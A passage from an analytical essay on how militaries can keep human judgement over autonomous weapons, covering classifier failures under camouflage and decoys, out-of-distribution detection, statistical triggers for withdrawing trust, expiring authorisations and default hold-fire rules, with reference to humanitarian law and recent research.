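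A flexible standard has advantages. A minimum of one minute per target would be too long for a ship under missile attack and perhaps too short for checking an old file on a building. Any rule detailed enough to cover every weapon would be out of date within a few years, while "appropriate" can apply to weapons not yet invented. Horowitz told FedScoop that the directive had established a strong commitment to human judgment, though parts of it needed updating.

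Critics reply that a standard this loose can justify almost anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. If an official approves a weapon that gives its operator three seconds to decide, an outsider cannot show that this was inappropriate, because there is no agreed measure of what is appropriate and the official's reasoning is usually not published.

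Courts have applied the vague standard of "reasonable care" to drivers and doctors for generations. This works because judges publish their decisions, so people can compare a new case with earlier ones and argue about the difference. The Pentagon's reviews create no such public record. Officials could publish some of their reasoning without naming the weapon, for example by explaining why they accepted a veto in one case and required approval in another.

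Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because an enemy who knew exactly how a battery identifies friendly aircraft could imitate one. That is a good reason to keep the criteria from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from inspectors or congressional committees with security clearance, or from allies whose pilots fly past the battery.

Weapon control statuses are also flexible, since commanders change them as the situation changes, but they give an investigator specific facts to check, which Directive 3000.09 does not. After a shootdown, the investigator can find out which status was in force, who set it, and what evidence the crew had that the aircraft was hostile. If the status was "tight" and the crew had not identified the aircraft, they broke the rule unless they were defending themselves.

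## Whether the line can be fixed in advance when conditions change

A commander who puts air-defence crews on "weapons tight" relies on information about air traffic that may be a few hours old. If the traffic changes, the status stays in force until someone notices the change and replaces the status. Any rule about when to trust a machine likewise depends on the conditions its writers expected.

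Suppose a standing order lets the operator of a munition that hunts rocket launchers strike whenever the camera and the radar both identify a launcher. When the staff wrote the order, 98 percent of the objects that both sensors identified as launchers were launchers. The order can go wrong if the sensors become less accurate, the mix of objects they detect changes, or the law now protects someone who was a lawful target a minute ago.

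Fog or new camouflage makes the sensors less accurate, but the labels on the screen look the same. If displaced people fill the road, a larger share of the identifications is wrong, but rechecking the sensors would reveal no fault. If the launcher's crew surrender, the label "launcher" is still correct, so an audit that checked only whether the weapon hit a launcher would count a strike that killed them as a success.

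| What changes | What the operator sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: fog, camouflage, decoys | The usual labels, often with the usual confidence | Checking what the weapon actually hit |
| Mix of objects: displaced people on the road | Flags that look no different from earlier ones | Counting the traffic |
| Legal status: surrender, injury, return to civilian use | A correct label | Someone watching the people or the building |

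Any fixed list of targets is legally provisional, because under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I an object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

### How far accuracy and confidence fall

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained software to find and identify 15 types of military vehicle, using 360 photographs of vehicles without camouflage. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines correct identification with accurate location, the software scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles camouflaged with branches, netting or special coatings. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicle still clearly visible, so detection from a drone could well be harder.

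The researchers then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss. Drawing black bars across the training photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the problem was that the software had not been trained on partly hidden vehicles. Because the data contained only military vehicles, the experiment doesn't show how often camouflage training would make the software mistake a grain truck for a launcher. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) also concludes that software for recognising military targets still needs training on images from the setting where it will be used.

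Lower accuracy would matter less if the software's confidence fell with it, because the operator would then have a warning. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether this happens in 16 image models that classify satellite and aerial pictures. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent under moderate simulated cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest. A fall was to be expected, since complete cloud hides the ground, but it is worrying that almost every model also became overconfident.

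The usual remedies did little. Rescaling a model's confidence to match its record on clear images still left a calibration error of 0.40 under moderate cloud for the models trained on satellite and aerial imagery. Letting the models decline the tenth of cases they were least confident about also stopped helping as the cloud thickened, because they were confident in many of their wrong answers. A buyer could not have used tests on clear images to pick the model that would be best calibrated under moderate cloud, because the rankings in the two conditions were almost unrelated (0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

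By contrast, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models were underconfident on familiar pictures and better calibrated on distorted ones. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the models' original underconfidence. But when the researchers corrected the underconfidence using familiar pictures, one model became worse calibrated under heavy distortion than it had been without any correction. An army that carefully tuned such a model on a test range might cause the same problem. The findings on ordinary photographs also did not hold for medical images, so they may not hold for thermal images of trucks.

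### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Enemies can deliberately change what a weapon sees. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple describes Russian military vehicles painted in bold stripes to hide them from Ukrainian drones that use AI. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the software learned from. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly.

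People don't need a copy of a weapon's software to paint a vehicle in a pattern that makes it harder for the weapon to detect. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that patterns designed against certain vehicle detectors cut the detection scores of other detectors by at least 47 percent.

Decoys, by contrast, give the software something to find. Russia sends armed drones together with unarmed ones that carry a reflector to make them look similar on radar. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that these decoys have made up half of some swarms. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports mannequins in trenches. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, suggests that a fake signature may fool a classifier only while the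 signature is new, because engineers can train the software on confirmed fakes. Maurin presents this as a hypothesis, not as something observed in battle.

Most of this deception makes a weapon miss real targets or waste munitions on false ones, which does not directly harm civilians. Civilians are probably in greater danger if an army responds by widening its target profile to catch striped or half-covered trucks, because the profile will then also match more of the civilian trucks on the road.

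### Recognising the unfamiliar

The simplest solution would be software that detects when an object is unlike anything in its training data and leaves it unclassified. The order could then tell operators to trust the machine except when it gives no classification.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Many of them measure a classifier's uncertainty about which of its known labels to choose, not whether any of those labels fits. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features it uses to tell trucks from cars. Across 14 image models, confidence-based methods set to accept 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. Larger models did better,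 but the problem remained.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested the case that matters most to an air-defence crew, an unfamiliar aircraft that resembles a familiar one. A classifier's confidence figures must add up to 100 percent across the types it knows. An unknown aircraft can therefore get a very high figure because it resembles one known type more than the others. Their example is a variant that the classifier wasn't trained on and that looks like a C-47, the military version of the DC-3 airliner.

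Of the unknown aircraft that received at least 90 percent confidence, a standard method using an older image model accepted 48 percent as known types. With a stronger model, which was much better at identifying the known aircraft, it accepted 87 percent. Chen and colleagues' method reduced this to 7 percent but also rejected 70 percent of the known aircraft, so a crew using it would have to identify most ordinary traffic themselves.

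"Unfamiliar" is also becoming harder to define. Testers used to count anything outside the list of trained categories, but models that learn from huge collections of captioned images recognise many things nobody listed. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 37 such models on pictures of 560 concepts. All recognised fewer than 60 percent of the harder pictures. Models released in 2025 scored slightly higher on these than those from 2024, at 52.4 against 51.4 percent, but lower in five of the seven categories. The tested models match images to text, and the most capable current AI systems might do better. *OODBench* (2026) found a notable drop in performance even on unusual pictures of common things. An operator who has learned where one version fails may have to relearn this for the next, even if it is better on average.

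### Whether anyone can list the exceptions

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty *open texture* and argues that nobody can remove it from rules, because people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want to happen in the cases they did not foresee.

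The second reason is more serious for weapons. If nobody imagined that civilians might flee a town in an abandoned rocket launcher, a line about it can easily be added to the order after it happens. But until then, nobody has decided how much destroying the launcher matters compared with the people inside, so the order doesn't contain that decision.

A rule can go wrong even in cases that seem clear. In 1958 Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart with the example of veterans who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule against vehicles in the park was hardly meant to exclude it. Similarly, a retired rocket launcher outside a museum would match a target profile even though it is only an exhibit.

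Engineers meet the same difficulty when they try to write the list. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognises targets in radar images, includes "novel target categories" among the things a good system must handle, but nobody can list those categories beforehand. Li and colleagues tried giving a classifier a category for "anything else". They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" category but failed on hamsters and mice, so the examples helped it reject only things that resembled them.

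But a full list is not always necessary. Staff who worry about the mix of vehicles on a road do not have to foresee every cause of heavier traffic, because a vehicle count will rise on a market day as well as during an evacuation. Counting wrongful strikes can likewise reveal a loss of accuracy whose cause nobody predicted, if someone can check the strikes. No such number summarises legal status, because somebody has to recognise a surrender, and people surrender in many ways.

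### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in when someone works out the details. Rules take more effort to write but less to apply than standards, so a rule is worth writing for situations that come up often in much the same form.

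On this reasoning, a rule suits a missile heading for a ship, because its speed and course resemble those of other missiles and the crew have no time to apply a standard. A standard suits surrender, and Additional Protocol I uses one, protecting anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The hard cases vary too much for a rule but leave too little time to apply a standard. An operator with ten seconds to judge a blurred figure beside a truck faces such a case, and the best remedy is to give the operator more time.

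Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, would judge a learning weapon as a whole. Following the lawyer Alan Schuller, Hua asks whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. If it is, the law would require no further human control while the weapon operates. Hua thinks that requiring human approval for every attack, or a constant ability to override the weapon, could even lead to more civilian deaths if the weapon eventually becomes better than people at telling targets apart.

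That argument counts against the view that more control is always better. But a prediction covers only the conditions expected when it was made. If the enemy then repaints its trucks, even a reasonable prediction may be worthless, and this standard doesn't require anyone to be watching. The UN report doesn't fill this gap, because states left out the predictability requirement that Human Rights Watch had asked them to restore.

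### Open sea and city

At the UN consultation in May 2025, several governments listed the circumstances that should determine how much human control a weapon needs. According to Varella, Ireland named the surroundings, how hard it is to distinguish targets from civilians and from wounded or surrendering fighters, how predictable the system is, and how well it can comply with the law. France added the system's transparency, how it learns and what data it uses, and noted that surroundings and targets may change over time. Mexico wanted people to be able to step in if the situation on the ground changed or the software evaluated a target in an unexpected way.

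These factors are a good checklist, but nobody has said how to weigh them against each other, so they don't settle cases like unpredictable software over an empty sea or very reliable software in a crowded street. They are more useful for comparing two settings.

| | Open sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fog, rough water and decoys, but few objects to confuse | Smoke, rubble and half-hidden objects |
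| Mix of objects | Ships arrive over hours, and most merchant ships broadcast their identity | Streets fill or empty within minutes |
| Legal status | Seldom changes, though a damaged warship may surrender | Soldiers enter and leave buildings, and fighters surrender or fall wounded |

A commander can reasonably decide more in advance at sea, because conditions change more slowly and there is more time to notice. But a neutral country's warship may still sail into the area unexpectedly, and it would closely match a profile for warships.

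Human Rights Watch objected at the same consultation that governments should start from the control people have over a weapon and ask which settings it suits, not the other way around. This order is better for a weapon already in flight, because if a munition is out of contact when the road fills with civilians, no one can add the control the new setting requires. The commander has to ask before launch whether the available control would still be enough if conditions got worse.

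### Triggers that withdraw trust

An order can include the conditions that will cancel it. Exceeding the traffic limit in a commander's advance directive is one such condition, and others could be visibility below two kilometres or the first report of a new decoy. When any of these conditions is met, operators stop acting directly on the machine's output and go back to checking every target.

The most obvious trigger is a rise in the number of mistakes, but it is surprisingly slow. Suppose that 2 percent of the munition's strikes normally hit the wrong thing, and that staff check the results in batches of 20. The order withdraws trust if three or more strikes in a batch were wrong. Then the enemy changes its camouflage and the error rate rises to 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that a batch sets off the alarm is

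1 − (0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ + 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸) = 0.32

The terms in brackets are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors. Two batches out of three still look acceptable, even though the error rate has risen fivefold. Staff can make the trigger more sensitive or check larger batches, but both have drawbacks.

| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm at 2% errors | Chance of an alarm at 10% errors |
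|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in 20 | 0.7% | 32% |
| 2 or more in 20 | 6% | 61% |
| 6 or more in 100 | 1.5% | 94% |

The last trigger looks excellent, but about ten wrongful strikes will have happened by the end of the batch.

In war, staff can't check many of the results. With the original trigger, the alarm comes after about 62 checked strikes on average. If staff can confirm only a quarter of the results, about 250 strikes will have taken place by then, 25 of them wrongful, compared with five at the old rate.

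The strikes staff can check may also be unrepresentative. A burning launcher is easy to recognise from a drone, but a burnt-out truck may remain ambiguous. If staff are half as likely to confirm the result of a wrongful strike as of a correct one, a true error rate of 10 percent will look like about 5 percent. The chance of an alarm in each batch then drops from 32 percent to about 9 percent.

Other triggers don't need confirmed results. In the earlier calculation, the classifier flagged 6.7 percent of passing vehicles when one in twenty was a launcher, and 2.9 percent when one in a hundred was. Staff could see that drop within the first thousand vehicles, from about 67 flags to 29. They could not tell from the drop alone whether launchers had become rarer, because camouflage that let the classifier find only a fifth of them would have almost the same effect. But in both cases only about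 a third of the flags would be right, so staff should stop relying on the flags before they look for the cause.

An enemy can defeat this trigger too. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near well-hidden real ones. If each dummy replaces one hidden launcher, the number of flags stays the same, but almost all of them are wrong. An enemy who learns that the first report of a new decoy suspends a weapon also has good reason to keep inventing decoys.

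### Authorisations that expire

An expiry time works even if nobody notices that conditions have changed. Permission to strike lapses unless an officer looks at fresh information and renews it. A weapon that may lose contact has to enforce the limit itself, by flying home or disabling itself when the time runs out.

How long an authorisation should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. If changes happen at random with an average time T between them, the chance of at least one change within time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). To keep that chance below 2 percent, the authorisation can last only about a fiftieth of T. That is about 29 minutes for a building whose use changes once a day on average, and about two days for a warship whose status changes once in a hundred days.

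Nobody knows these averages well, and changes don't happen at a steady rate. When fighting reaches a neighbourhood, half its buildings may change use within an hour, so an authorisation based on an average would last too long. Still, the comparison suggests that a sensible expiry time for a city may be shorter than the time some weapons spend looking for a target, which would make those weapons unsuitable there.

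With frequent renewal, an officer responsible for 40 buildings would have to make about 80 renewals an hour, or one every 45 seconds. After a few days in which nothing changed, the officer may well renew them without looking.

### Retesting after a change

The American directive already requires a new review after a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings. The experiment with camouflaged vehicles illustrates why an average score is not enough. Training on artificial camouflage raised the score for vehicles under foliage from 54.1 to 74.2. The score for vehicles with special coatings that also hide them from other sensors went from 75.4 to 70.9, a difference within the variation between training runs. When Stein and colleagues tuned the image generator to imitate these coatings and used more of its pictures, the score for coated vehicles reached 79.8, but the score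 for vehicles under foliage fell to 62.9.

Testers have to repeat the test for each condition that matters. If they need about 600 civilian vehicles to establish that the false-target rate is below 0.5 percent, they would need about 3,000 to cover five combinations of weather and camouflage. An enemy can still create an untested condition in an afternoon by repainting a truck.

Some software also changes without anyone issuing an update. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, studied image classifiers that adjust to new conditions as they work. These classifiers are supposed to ignore unfamiliar kinds of object when they adjust, but they did so imperfectly. A weapon that adjusts this way could learn from the decoys that were fooling it. A military can avoid the problem by freezing the software between tests, but then the weapon can't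 adapt to new conditions during that time.

Most retesting rules apply only when the weapon changes. If the enemy adopts new netting, the software version stays the same and the test certificate still looks valid, but it no longer describes how well the weapon works. Retesting rules should therefore also apply when troops report something new in the field, though this depends on someone recognising it as new.

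### Holding fire by default

Even if no list of exceptions can be complete, an order can state what the weapon should do in cases the list leaves out. For the munition hunting launchers, the obvious choice is to hold fire and ask a person. The weapon will then miss some launchers, but it will not kill civilians because the order failed to cover a case.

On a ship, the same default would leave the crew defenceless against a new type of missile, because they would hold fire at every fast object with an unfamiliar radar signature. A better order for them might be to fire at anything that approaches at missile speed on a collision course, unless it matches a known friendly pattern. The people who write these orders have to choose a default separately for each weapon and mission, based on which mistake they fear most.

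An enemy can also exploit a weapon that holds fire on anything unfamiliar, since painting stripes on a truck will stop the weapon from attacking it. The army using the weapon can respond by sending the picture to a person, who will usually recognise a striped truck as a truck. This works as long as the communications link is up and the operator has few such pictures to examine.

The default also applies only once a person or a machine detects that the case is unusual. The classifier labels the launcher with a surrendering crew as an ordinary launcher, and it can label the unknown aircraft as a familiar one with 90 percent confidence. In both cases the order's normal permission to fire would apply instead of its default.

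### Who decides that a trigger applies

Doctrine can arguably specify triggers and procedures, but not which targets to accept. One objection is that this only moves the need for judgement from the targets to the triggers. If trust lapses when there is "unusual civilian movement", someone has to judge what is unusual. Further guidance would also need interpreting. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that rules for applying rules would themselves need rules, so at some stage a person has to use judgement.

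The objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems to, because the new judgement can be much easier than the old one. It is easier to tell whether traffic has passed 50 vehicles an hour than whether this truck is a launcher. A different person can make that judgement, with better information and more than ten seconds to decide. The Interagency Institute, an organisation that spoke at the 2025 consultation, warned that control fails when operations move faster than people can follow. A military could turn that warning into a trigger anyone can measure by suspending automatic attacks whenever candidate targets arrive faster than the operators can review them.

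The objection is much stronger against triggers that merely restate the original question. "Withdraw trust if the target may be surrendering" doesn't help the operator. A list of signs, such as raised hands, a white cloth or an abandoned weapon, is better, though it will miss some surrenders and a soldier may fake one. When the question is a target's legal status, triggers can show people where to look, but people must still make most of the judgement at the time.

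People may also recognise a trigger and disregard it, as commanders reportedly did with warnings about old data before the Minab strike. It might have helped if the warning had blocked the strike until a named officer cleared it and recorded why, whereas a better definition of "old" would not have. As with weapon control statuses, a junior officer could be allowed to suspend trust in the system while only a senior one could restore it, since a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than a mistaken permission, at least for attacks that can wait.

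Doctrine can sometimes give answers in advance, so the modest conclusion concedes too much in that respect. A military can decide today that its autonomous weapons will never attack people, or never operate in cities, and a change in the weather will not make that order more dangerous to civilians. The military may lose some opportunities or leave its own troops exposed. An order that always permits an attack is much harder to defend, since a single unforeseen fact can make the attack unlawful. Even prohibitions can require judgement in borderline cases. A hospital keeps its protection under IHL unless the enemy uses it for acts harmful to the other side, and even then attackers must normally give a warning and a reasonable time to stop. A military can easily program a weapon to avoid every building with a red cross on the roof, but a person would have to decide whether the protection had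 ended.
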